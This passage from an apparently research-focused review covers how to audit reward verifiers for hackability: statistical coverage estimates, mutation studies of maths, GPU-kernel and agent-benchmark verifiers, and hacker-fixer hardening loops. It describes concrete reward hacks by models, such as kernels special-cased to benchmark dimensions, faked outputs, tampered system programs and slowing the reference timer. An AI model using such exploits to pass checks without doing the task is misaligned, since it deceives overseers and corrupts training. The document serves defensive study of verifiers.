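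The three runs made 28 + 29 + 28 = 85 finds, covering 35 different tasks. Of these tasks, 29 turned up in at least two runs, so 6 turned up in only one. The other 79 finds were spread over the 29 tasks, so 8 turned up in two runs and 21 in all three.

Good-Turing puts the missing mass at 6/85, or about 7%. This is the expected share of new tasks among the finds of a fourth run, equivalent to 2 new tasks out of 28. A fuller formula that Böhme gives for samples of this kind lowers the share to about 3%, or slightly less than one new task. Chao's estimator, with a correction for the small number of runs, gives a total of

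35 + (2/3) × 6²/(2 × 8) = 36.5 tasks.

The search therefore appears to have found about 96% of the hackable tasks. It also meets the proposed rule for trusting such estimates, because fewer tasks turned up exactly once than exactly twice.

But replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 had raised the count from 11 to 28. The figure of 36.5 estimates how many tasks Sonnet 5.5 can hack with this prompt, and a stronger model might hack 45 of the 49. The counts of 6, 8 and 21 would be the same either way, because a task that Sonnet 5.5 can never hack does not affect them. Without the reference fix, which is closer to a policy's position in training, the same model hacked only about 16 tasks per run.

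The estimate is also imprecise. For 85 independent observations, the guarantee quoted earlier has a margin of 56 percentage points, and finds from the same run aren't independent. The calculation counts tasks rather than exploits. A task with ten exploits counts once, so a developer who fixes the exploit the attacker used may leave the other nine in place.

A different search method can also find weaknesses that an attacker misses. In another part of the audit, Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in standard ways such as scaling the numbers or adding noise, and ran them through the tasks' verifiers. Five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked none of these five tasks in single attempts. As an agent with up to an hour per task, it also failed to hack the four it finished. More runs of the same attacker might still have found nothing,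 which would have made the search look complete.

### Samples that contain no hacks

Developers can avoid relying on a separate attacker by sampling from the model that is about to be trained. If they check *n* independent outputs and find no hacks, the usual 95% upper limit on the hack rate is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. This is because the chance of seeing no hacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*, and this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean outputs, the limit is about 0.1%.

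A probe suite can't provide this guarantee. The rule requires random outputs from the model, but developers choose their probes, so a verifier that rejects 3,000 probes may still accept something the model produces often. The developer also can't rely on the verifier to identify the clean outputs, so somebody has to use another method to check the ones it accepts, as Rajan did with the reference fixes.

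A limit of 0.1% may be good enough for a model that won't change, but it offers little protection if the model is about to be trained. Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 can make hacks up to about 22,000 times as common, so hacks on a given prompt must start below about one in 2.2 million outputs to stay under 1%. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 6.6 million samples with no hacks for that prompt, as many responses as 26,000 training steps at 256 responses per step. Halving β would raise the requirement to about 146 billion samples, and without a penalty no number of samples would be enough.

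Developers also tend to check their results during testing and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates ordinary confidence limits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the missing mass that remains valid whenever testing stops. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler loses money when new failures appear and gains money when they don't, so a large enough fortune is evidence that the chance is below the threshold.

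One test of the method used records of people using coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of seeing a new kind was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. The rule of three gives a 10% limit after only 30 sessions with no new kind, but here new kinds kept appearing.

A developer can also peek by looking at the results and then estimating how much remains unfound in whichever hack family looks worst. Guarantees for a family chosen in advance don't automatically cover one chosen this way. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) provides an estimator for this case, which applies Good-Turing only to the part of the data the developer singled out.

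The method by Li, Hays and colleagues depends on the missing mass never rising. In a fixed system, each discovery leaves one fewer unseen possibility, so an upper limit that held earlier still holds. They point out that if the probabilities could change arbitrarily between observations, the problem would be hopeless, because past observations would carry no information about future ones.

Training violates this condition because it can amplify an exploit that was too rare to appear in any sample. The missing mass then rises even though the verifier has not changed.

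Li, Hays and colleagues allow the test tasks to differ from those in real use, as long as the tester knows the ratio of each task's probabilities in the two settings and that ratio has an upper limit. Their result covers changes in the tasks, not in the model, but similar reasoning explains the 6.6 million samples. For a fixed model, 300 clean samples would be enough to show that hacks make up less than 1% of its outputs, and the amplification limit multiplies that number by 22,000.

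These methods are therefore more useful for a single saved version of a model. A developer can pause training, draw 3,000 fresh outputs from the current version and obtain a limit that is valid for that version on those prompts. If training resumes, the developer has to draw a new sample.

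## Mutation studies of verifiers

A direct way to measure a verifier's blind spots is to give it outputs that are wrong for a known reason and count how many it accepts. Three studies from 2026 did this by altering short answers (Ray), GPU programs (Du and colleagues) and the actions of agents (Abrich). All three found verifiers that caught some families of error reliably and missed others almost completely. Where researchers tested a suite on held-out errors, those errors came from families the suite already covered.

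### Buggy and strict verifiers

Ray wrote pairs of verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured messages that specify what a program should run and with which inputs. One verifier in each pair had deliberate bugs, and the other was stricter. Ray then used fixed rules to generate wrong submissions and ran both verifiers on them. The rates below are averages over ten runs.

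| Verifier | Examples of transformations | Wrong cases per run | Buggy version accepts | Strict version accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | contradictory answers, missing answer marker, decimals near the right value | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | wrong tool name, wrong value, duplicate field, call buried in other text | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Code | stored answers to visible tests, printing the expected text, wrong return type | 100 | 56% | 0% |

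The labels marking these submissions as correct or incorrect come from the design of the task, and nobody inspected the submissions one by one. Ray describes the strict verifier as a stand-in for correctness, not a proof of it, and warns that its result of zero applies only to the generated cases. That result is also close to guaranteed, because the strict verifiers check for the same mistakes that the transformations introduce.

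A false-positive rate of zero can mean that the verifier never judged the content. Ray ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator, which accepted none of them but also failed to parse any. Ray therefore recommends reporting a verifier's false-positive rate together with the number of cases it could parse. In the same exercise, the open-source library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths answers. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task requires.

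Ray also added the strict checks one at a time, which partly shows how far a repair for one kind of mistake protects against others. For tool calls, the false-positive rate fell from 87% to 75%, 37%, 25%, 12% and finally 0%. Four of the five checks removed 62 or 63 of the 500 cases each, as we would expect if each stopped only one of the eight kinds of transformation Ray used. In maths, the single check requiring a marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%, presumably because several kinds of mistake relied on the verifier picking up an unmarked number. The next check, for contradictory answers, removed no more false positives. It may still be useful, but the suite had no remaining probe that could show this.

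The study includes held-out transformations, which Ray says alter the surface form "without changing the underlying bug class." They worked about as well as the originals. The buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected 51% of all maths cases, 89% of tool calls and 53% of code cases, compared with 50%, 87% and 56% for the originals. This is good evidence that the bugs don't depend on exact wording, so one probe can stand for many similar ones, but it isn't evidence about other classes of bug.

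Bugs this large are also easy to find. Ray's random search of a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within four queries in all 100 maths trials and all 100 tool-call trials.

### Ten thousand faults in GPU programs

Du and colleagues worked with KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast GPU programs (kernels) to replace slower reference programs. The official check runs both programs on five random inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance. Developers also use such checks as rewards.

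The team took correct kernels for 188 problems and applied about 120 rules for changing the source code, which produced 10,303 mutants. They discarded 1,594 that did not compile and another 456 that were duplicates or equivalent to the original. They confirmed faults in 7,384 of the remaining 8,253 mutants, counting a fault only if a valid input had exposed it.

An input is valid if the correct kernel passes on it. Some inputs are invalid because computers round numbers as they add them, so two correct kernels that add in different orders give slightly different totals. In one long sum of positive and negative numbers, multiplying the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel outside the tolerance. A developer therefore can't keep making the inputs more extreme until every fault shows.

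The official check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 confirmed faults, or 16.9%.

| Family | Example of a mutation | Mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | replace + with − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | read the wrong element of an array | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | return the last of several equal maxima instead of the first | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | skip the last item in a loop | 1,735 | 22.9% |
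| Synchronisation | let one thread read before another has finished writing | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | keep fewer digits in a running total | 271 | 78.6% |

(The published family counts add up to 7,362, slightly below the total.)

The overall miss rate depends heavily on which rules produce the most mutants. Arithmetic faults are the easiest to catch and make up 45% of the pool. If each family had equal weight, the miss rate would be about 28%. The miss rate for precision mutants depends heavily on one rule, which stores the output with 16-bit precision. That rule produced 183 of the 271 precision mutants, and the check missed 169 of those 183. Without it, the miss rate for the family would be about 50%. These percentages are useful for comparing checks on the same mutants, but they don't estimate how often a check would miss a model's errors.

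Many of the misses result from the range of the test inputs rather than from chance in sampling them. The official inputs always lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a kernel that omits it is still correct on every such input. Increasing the number of random inputs from five to five thousand would not expose this fault if they came from the same range.

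Du and colleagues also mutated 48 whole neural networks, in which up to 140 kernels run in sequence. The official inputs missed at least 17.3% of confirmed faults in these networks. Of all distinct mutants, whether or not they were confirmed as faults, 43.0% survived, compared with 25.7% for the smaller problems. Faults in the first half of a network survived somewhat more often than faults near the end, which fits How Tai Wah's prediction that longer chains hide more errors. Survival varied much more with the type of network. About 90% of mutants survived in VGG-19, a long stack of similar layers, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which has 51 kernels but rescales its values and has branching paths.

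### What "held-out" means for the GPU faults

The team used its record of which inputs exposed which mutants to choose better inputs. For each problem, a program picked the input that caught the most mutants, then the one that caught the most of the remaining mutants, and so on. The best pairs of inputs usually combined an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular kind of fault.

| Inputs per problem | All confirmed mutants caught | Held-out mutants caught |
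|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 5 random | 83.1% | 82.9% |

Two well-chosen inputs therefore do much better than five random ones. The 100% score is certain with enough inputs, because a mutant counts as confirmed only if at least one available input exposes it. If all 869 unconfirmed mutants were real faults that the chosen inputs missed, two inputs per problem would catch about 88% of the full set instead of 98%. Some of the 869 are probably equivalent to the original, so the true figure should lie between 88% and 98%.

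For the held-out column, Du and colleagues split each problem's mutants in half by a hash of their identifiers, which is effectively random. They chose inputs using one half and scored them on the other, which guards against inputs that happen to suit a few mutants. The drop of about three points at two inputs is small.

But a random split within each problem can put similar mutants in both halves. Suppose a program has four loops, and one rule makes a mutant from each by skipping the loop's last step. Two of these mutants might go into the half used for choosing inputs and two into the half used for scoring. An input that gives the last item a very large value would probably expose all four. The 94.8% therefore measures how well the inputs catch new mutants from known families, in problems the team had already studied. Du and colleagues interpret it similarly, as evidence that the inputs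 capture families of faults and not just individual ones.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, held out whole tasks instead. They took 75 mutants that five random inputs had missed but further testing had exposed. For each mutant, they used results from other tasks to recommend up to eight kinds of test, then checked whether any of these had exposed it. Recommendations specific to the mutant's fault class succeeded for 48 of the 75, and a single general ranking succeeded for 51. Results were incomplete for another 7 mutants with the class-specific recommendations and another 24 with the general ranking, so both counts could be too low.

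These numbers aren't directly comparable with 94.8%, because all 75 mutants had already escaped random testing, and the team matched recommendations against old records instead of running new suites. Holding out tasks is a harder test than splitting each problem's mutants, but it doesn't hold out families. The class-specific recommendations work only because the same class of fault has appeared in other tasks.

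### Why a hardened check could not reach two families

A developer can also weaken a suite by holding constant the feature that would reveal a fault. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, strengthened the official KernelBench check after finding models that exploited it. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the exact dimensions used by the benchmark, and ran a proper ReLU otherwise. Returning the input unchanged is correct for positive numbers, and it made the kernel appear 374 times faster than the reference.

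Testing that kernel on arrays of other sizes would have triggered the honest code, so Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions fixed and changed the values. They tightened the tolerance and ran each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed the fake ReLU.

Du and colleagues found that this hardened check caught 8.5 percentage points more of their mutants than the official one did. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5. They also concluded that the check's design prevents it from catching boundary and indexing faults.

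Multiplying the values in an array never changes its shape, so no number of scaled inputs can expose a fault that appears only at other shapes. GPU kernels usually process an array in blocks. If each block holds 256 numbers, an array of 1,024 fills four blocks exactly, and a kernel that skips any leftover numbers still gives the right answer. On an array of 1,000, it would skip the last 232. A kernel that uses the number of rows where it needs the number of columns is likewise correct on every square matrix, whatever the values. The official inputs already catch most boundary and indexing mutants, because those mutants also give wrong answers at the original dimensions.

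Zhang and colleagues chose not to test kernels on other dimensions, because programmers often make a kernel faster by writing it for one set of dimensions, and such tests would punish a legitimate optimisation. Some wrong kernels still passed. Two language models reviewed 453 kernels that had passed the hardened check and still beat the reference for speed. Both flagged the same six, and the team judged four of them to be genuine hacks. One, from the model Kimi K2.6, paired each target value with a row instead of a column in a square table of about a billion random numbers. The required output was an average over the whole table, so the kernel gave almost the same result as a correct one under all four scalings. The table's square shape also helped hide the indexing error.

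Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted nine bugs by hand and tested the kernels on inputs of varied shapes. The new tests caught all nine bugs without rejecting any of 15 correct kernels. One bug affected only arrays that don't fill their last block. The kernel with this bug passed at all 10 ordinary sizes but failed at 6 of 10 sizes chosen to test boundaries. Sarkar concluded that catching bugs of this kind requires better inputs, while catching bugs that add a small constant error requires a tighter tolerance. Catching all nine planted bugs is weak evidence that the tests would catch others, but the comparison between sizes is informative because the bug stayed the same.

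Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's method from its description, using input values that spanned six orders of magnitude, and found that it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own tests rejected no correct kernels, so the errors may come from the reconstruction. The result still confirms that harsher inputs need to be checked against correct programs.

### Descriptions of families and examples of faults

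Du and colleagues compared several options for what to tell a language model when asking it to write new tests. They ran the comparison on 30 problems, using 1,154 mutants that the official inputs had missed.

| Information given to the test generator | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| None (random inputs) | 21.6% |
| A warning that the tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| The fault families and the safe range of input sizes | 61.0% |
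| The source code of concrete mutants | 57.3% |

They suggest that the generator fitted its tests too closely to the ten or so mutants it saw, while the description of families helped it catch the whole range. If so, a developer might do better to describe a family of reward hacks to a test writer than to give examples.

However, the comparison somewhat favors the generator with the description of families, which accumulated several sets of tests per problem while the others had one attempt each. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates its lead over the simple warning, but say it doesn't change the order of the results. The last two rows differ by only 3.7 points, so the extra attempts could plausibly account for the difference.

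The last row also leaves out 62 mutants, because the evaluation program skipped a problem that had crashed twice. Even if the generator had caught all 62, its score would have been 59.6%, so the omission doesn't explain the gap. The families in the description came from the same measurements that supplied the mutants, so this experiment also concerns known families.

### Planted faults and natural ones

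Du and colleagues did a preliminary check of how well their mutants represent models' errors. They asked a language model to write optimised kernels for 60 problems without showing it the fault families. Three of the kernels were wrong. One did not compile, one crashed because it read memory without checking the limits, and one computed wrong values. The last two fit existing families, but two bugs are too few to show that the families cover most model errors. The model was also trying to solve the task, so the check provides little evidence about deliberate shortcuts.

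*KernelMutate*, by Li and colleagues, examined 838 kernels that other projects had released. A test on five random inputs rejected 177 and accepted 548. In broader tests, 136 of those 548 (25%) failed at the original numerical precision. Another 362 failed only on lower-precision inputs, nearly always because they did not run, which may not count as an error if no one had claimed that they supported such inputs.

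One of the 136 kernels returned the right output but overwrote the negative numbers in its input, which the reference program left alone. The official inputs contain no negative numbers, so they couldn't reveal this. The mistake also differs from the ones above because the kernel did what the task asked but then changed something else.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Abrich's study of agent benchmarks is mainly about this sort of mistake. A correct run of a task must satisfy both a postcondition, which is what must be true at the end (for example, that a form contains the requested values), and a frame condition, which is what must stay the same (for example, that no other field has changed). A verifier that checks only the postcondition will accept an agent that does the job but damages something else.

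Abrich edited correct runs from two benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Some edits broke the postcondition by leaving out the last change, entering a wrong value, or claiming success without doing anything. Others broke the frame condition by repeating the last change or filling in a field that the task never mentioned. Abrich confirmed errors with a separate check of the stored data, which counted the changes to each table in AppWorld and read the saved record in WorkArena.

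| Edit | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 runs, all rejected | 93 runs, 84 rejected, 9 accepted but harmless |
| Unrequested change | 48 runs, 9 rejected, 6 false positives, 33 accepted but unconfirmed | 36 runs, 36 false positives |

The nine harmless runs left out a field whose default value was already correct, so neither verifier wrongly accepted any planted omission or wrong value. Both verifiers also rejected all 118 runs that were correct for a nearly identical task but wrong for the one at hand, such as a payment of a different amount.

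The six false positives in AppWorld were the duplicate writes, three in the payment task and three in a task that adds songs to a queue. In WorkArena, the developers had anticipated the problem, and a script in the web page raises a flag when an agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which normally erases the flag before the verifier can read it.

Running the verifier after every field entry let it catch extra choices in drop-down menus and any extra field that the agent filled in first. It still gave full reward to all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text field, or a link to another record, just before submitting. The page registers such an entry only when the cursor leaves the field, and by then the agent is already clicking "submit".

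These results do not establish that the verifiers catch every omission and miss every side effect. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code and acknowledges that the contrast "partly reflects where we looked." The counts are also not fully independent. Variants of one task nearly always received the same verdict, so the six duplicates amount to two missing checks. The 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields, three runs each, on two kinds of form. Abrich had planned 84 pairs of edited and correct runs, but 48 gave no usable result, mostly because serial numbers changed or the browser could not fill in a field.

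A study by Sun, also from 2026, gives the pattern some independent support. According to Abrich, Sun altered the final data from correct runs in three agent benchmarks, and the verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all in one benchmark, ToolSandbox, and all changed data outside the task.

Abrich's study has no held-out set of edits. A check on the number of new records caught all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs, but it was designed for those duplicates. A more revealing test used 13 older agent runs that the original verifier had accepted. The repaired verifier accepted all 13, including one in which the agent had queued the right songs and then started playing music without being asked. Counting the songs in the queue can't detect playback, so the repair for one kind of unrequested change missed another.

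### Known families and new ones

The held-out tests in these studies differ mainly in how much they keep the same.

| Study | What the researchers held out | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | New wording or format | Class of bug |
| Du and colleagues | Half of the mutants in each problem | Problems, rules and fault families |
| *KernelMutate* | Whole tasks | Fault classes |
| Abrich | Nothing | – |

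None of them holds out an entire family. To do that with the GPU faults, a researcher could set aside every boundary mutant, choose inputs using the other five families, and count how many boundary mutants those inputs catch. Du and colleagues have released the data needed to choose inputs this way. But many of their candidate inputs came from a language model that had information about all the families, so a clean test would need new inputs from a generator with no information about boundary faults.

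Whether protection carries over between families of hacks would depend on how the researcher defines a family. Ray lists loose extraction and missing markers as separate classes of bug, yet requiring a marked answer deals with much of both. Protection can therefore appear to carry over from one family to another, when the same result would only be further evidence of success within a family if the two classes were counted as one. A useful experiment would hold out hacks that exploit a different part of the verifier, rather than hacks that merely have a different name. The coupling effect offers little reassurance here because it concerns complex faults made from simple ones that the tests already catch.

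Methods for auditing verifiers can also fail to transfer between benchmarks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports that an audit of τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, did not transfer to a second, independently built benchmark.

A high score on known families can be misleading once training begins. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 hacks, 900 from families that the suite covers and 100 from families it doesn't. If the verifier rejects 94.8% of the first group and none of the second, it stops about 85% of the hacks. But it rewards 47 from the first group and 100 from the second, so about two-thirds of the rewarded hacks come from families outside the suite. Researchers have studied this effect on KernelBench by letting attackers adapt to the check.

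## Attack and repair experiments with known and fresh exploits

Mutation studies test a verifier on wrong answers chosen in advance. In an attack-and-repair experiment, one model looks for exploits, another repairs the verifier, and the first then attacks the repaired version. This is closer to training because the attacker can respond to the defence. The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows.

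### An audit of terminal benchmarks

Much of this research uses terminal benchmarks, in which an agent types commands into a sandboxed computer to complete a task such as configuring a server. Each task has its own tests, which serve as the verifier. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks by telling three models to pass the tests without doing the work. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, and further attacks confirmed 331 of them as hackable, which is 18% of all the tasks audited.

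The dataset includes 3,632 successful hacks, and one hack can belong to several families. The largest family, hollow implementations, has 2,243 hacks that pass the tests but contain no real logic. Other families include 1,071 hacks that made up the expected output and 428 that replaced or altered system programs.

Those figures come from the April 2026 version of the audit. Two later papers by overlapping teams report the same 3,632 hacks, but the June paper lists 323 of 1,968 environments as hackable and the October paper lists 409 of 1,860. The 1,968 total includes some tasks twice because the benchmarks overlap. Both papers report 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, so the increase comes from the other four, where the number rose from 85 to 171.

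Many tasks had more than one exploit. In a SETA task about configuring a virtual display, agents passed the tests with fake packages, a fake process or a fake program. A repair that blocks one of these exploits can leave the other two open, so a developer has to keep searching for others after each repair.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this search. Their loop has three roles:

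1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. After a failure, it sees a summary of what went wrong.
2. The fixer studies a successful hack and edits the verifier to reject it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again.

The hacker then attacks the new version. The loop stops when all three attempts fail or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Zhong and colleagues also let the hacker read the verifier's code and let fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

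The team tested the loop on KernelBench, the GPU benchmark used in the mutation studies. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out, which produced 133 attacks. The original verifier accepted 62% of them, and the hardened one accepted none. The success rate of attacks without hints also fell to zero, from 76% for Gemini and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. All these figures are for one matrix-multiplication task, which the team chose because the tasks they hardened all use the same verifier.

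The team generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. They argue that this is equivalent to generating fresh attacks for each version, because an attacker that sees neither the verifier nor its reward would submit the same thing either way. That holds for such an attacker, but a policy in training sees its reward and changes its submissions in response. The fixed attacks had all failed since round 8, but the loop's own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

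At round 8, the verifier was also rejecting every honest solution. To save time, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution did not use the standard method of loading custom GPU code, so the fixer could block the method without causing the reference solution to fail. After the run, the team showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected, and the fixer relaxed two of the verifier's checks. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and the attacks still failed.

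On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used benchmark, the gains were smaller. The team used eight documented exploits, all of which tamper with software that the verifier later relies on. Their success rate fell from 50% to 39%, and 92% of the tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of them. The success rate of attacks without hints fell further, from 39% to 17%. The loop also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed, from 76% to 65%.

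Repairs can make a verifier easier to attack. When the hacker could not read the code, hardening raised the success rate of the documented exploits from 43% to 51%, after the team excluded honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried the kind of tampering these exploits rely on, so the fixer left it open while adding new code that the exploits could use.

### Old exploits and new searches

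*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared old exploits with new searches for exploits on ten agent benchmarks. The automated attacker earned near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. A coding agent then repaired each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working.

Rerunning only those exploits would have made the repairs look successful. But when the attacker searched again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the two benchmarks' design, since a patch helps little if the agent can still alter the environment where the tests run.

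On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The same automated attacker did all the searching, so a different or stronger one might still find exploits.

### Three kinds of attacker

A follow-up study in October 2026 varied what the attacker knew. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each verifier into its own sandbox and then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. They tested the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks under three conditions:

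- **No hints.** The attacker sees the task and its working environment, and is told to cheat.
- **Documented exploits.** It also receives descriptions of eight known exploits, but not the verifier's code.
- **Sight of the code.** It receives the current verifier's code and the list of files that the verifier will read, but no exploit descriptions.

Each attacker had three attempts per task in each condition. A task counts as hacked if at least one attempt succeeds, so the share of tasks hacked is never lower than the share of successful attempts. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

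| Attack | Measure | Original | After isolation | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | Tasks | 87.3% | 47.1% | 17.6% |
| No hints | Attempts | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Documented exploits | Tasks | 100.0% | 27.5% | 6.9% |
| Documented exploits | Attempts | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Sight of the code | Tasks | 100.0% | 99.0% | 71.6% |
| Sight of the code | Attempts | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

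After hardening, all three attackers (Opus, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did worse when given the documented exploits as hints than when given no hints. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed hints lose their relevance as the environment changes. A developer who tested these verifiers only with known exploits would therefore have overestimated their security, even against an attacker given no hints.

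The attempts without hints also show why both measures are useful. Opus succeeded in about 37 of 306 attempts. All the successes were on the same 18 tasks, where about two-thirds of attempts worked. Opus failed all three attempts on each of the other 84 tasks, but this is weak evidence that any one of them is secure. If an exploit works one time in ten, three attempts will all fail 73% of the time.

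The 102 tasks are not typical of the benchmark, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that their hardening model could both solve and hack. The rates also depend on the test procedure. Documented exploits worked in 50% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts on the original tasks in June but only 23% in October. The two tests used different tasks, and each attempt had one exploit to follow in June but all eight in October. The October team also excluded honest solutions.

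### Weaker models against stronger ones

In both studies, the models in the loop were weaker than the attackers used in the final tests. Researchers call this weak-to-strong hardening. It is meant to prepare verifiers for future models, because flaws that were harmless when a benchmark was built can become exploitable as agents improve (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026).

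The loop compensates for the weaker hacker by letting it read the code. In October, this hacker was GPT-5.6-Luna. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from it during hardening, Opus 5 later succeeded in 25.8% of attempts without hints, compared with 12.1% after the full procedure. When Opus 5 could see the code, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full procedure.

An experiment from June shows that a weak hacker's failure to find exploits can be misleading. In one version of the KernelBench loop, the hacker could not read the code and the fixers did not share repairs. The loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found nothing more. Without any hints, Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its attacks on the resulting verifier, the same rate as before the repairs.

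These tests compare models that were available at the same time, so they don't show how well the repairs would hold up against a later generation.

### KernelBench with and without the code

The gap between attackers was widest on KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra, another of the weaker models, to harden 53 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which each attacker succeeded at least once in three attempts.

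| Attacker | No hints | Documented exploits | Sight of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 1.9% | 75.5% |

The Opus results in every column come from the same model and the same verifiers. The verifiers looked secure in two tests but were hackable on 47 of 53 tasks in the third. The repairs were therefore far from complete for the verifier, though they may have been nearly complete for an attacker that can't read the code and has only three attempts.

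Two details make the zeros less reassuring. The paper's main text calls the exploits in the second column publicly documented, but an appendix says they summarise hacks from preliminary hardening runs, so they are less independent of the repairs than the June collection was. An attack also had to report at least a tenfold speedup to count as successful. A fake threefold speedup would therefore count as a failed attack, though it could still earn extra reward in training.

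One task was to write a faster program to average the values in a large array. The fixer made five repairs, and the hacker then failed three times, so the loop labelled the verifier robust. Opus later found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor that the timer didn't measure.

### Does a policy need to read the code?

One could object that the 88.7% is irrelevant because a policy in training usually can't read the verifier. Zhong and colleagues describe the realistic attacker as one that sees only the task and its working environment, and they give an example in which access to the verifier's code made a difference. On one KernelBench task, the loop's hacker raised its reported speedup by slowing down the reference program. Hackers with the code found this exploit twice, but none of 49 attempts without the code did.

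However, a policy gets far more attempts than these attackers. Suppose a policy without the code finds an exploit once in 1,000 outputs. A test with three attempts on each of 53 tasks would miss it 85% of the time. In a training run with 40,960 outputs, the exploit would appear about 41 times even if training never reinforced it.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) show how quickly rare hacks can spread. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 256 programming tasks with exploitable verifiers. Hacking stayed low for 50 steps, then passed their threshold for a sustained rise at step 72, after about 18,400 outputs. On 120 separate tasks, hacks rose from none in 960 outputs before training to 83% of outputs afterward.

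This policy had some advantages over an attacker that can't see any of the verifier. Its initial training included 3,000 examples of hacking, and many of the tasks exposed test files or expected answers. Lu and colleagues used only one random seed. The experiment shows that a model that produces no hacks in a sizeable sample can soon hack most of the time, but it doesn't show that reward alone would lead a policy to the exploits that Opus found by reading code.

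The verifier's code may not stay secret either. KernelBench's original verifier is public, so a model may have seen it in training. The result when the attacker can read the code is therefore a useful measure of how many exploits remain, although it probably overstates what a typical policy would find. The result without hints could greatly understate what a policy would find over a long training run.

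### One repair or repeated search

A probe suite is a fixed bank of attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested how well such a bank works as a basis for repairs. For each Terminal Bench task, they attacked the isolated verifier up to 45 times, collected up to 15 successful attacks, and made one repair. In the full loop, by contrast, the hacker searched again after every accepted repair.

The single repair had a gated version, which had to pass checks meant to protect honest solutions, and an ungated version without those checks. The loop's checks were a review of the edit, a rerun of known honest solutions, and a new attempt by a solver with no hints. The table gives shares of Opus 5's attempts.

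| Repair method | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without hints | Attacks that succeed with sight of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, gated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, ungated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Loop, 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Loop, 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Loop, 15 rounds, ungated | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

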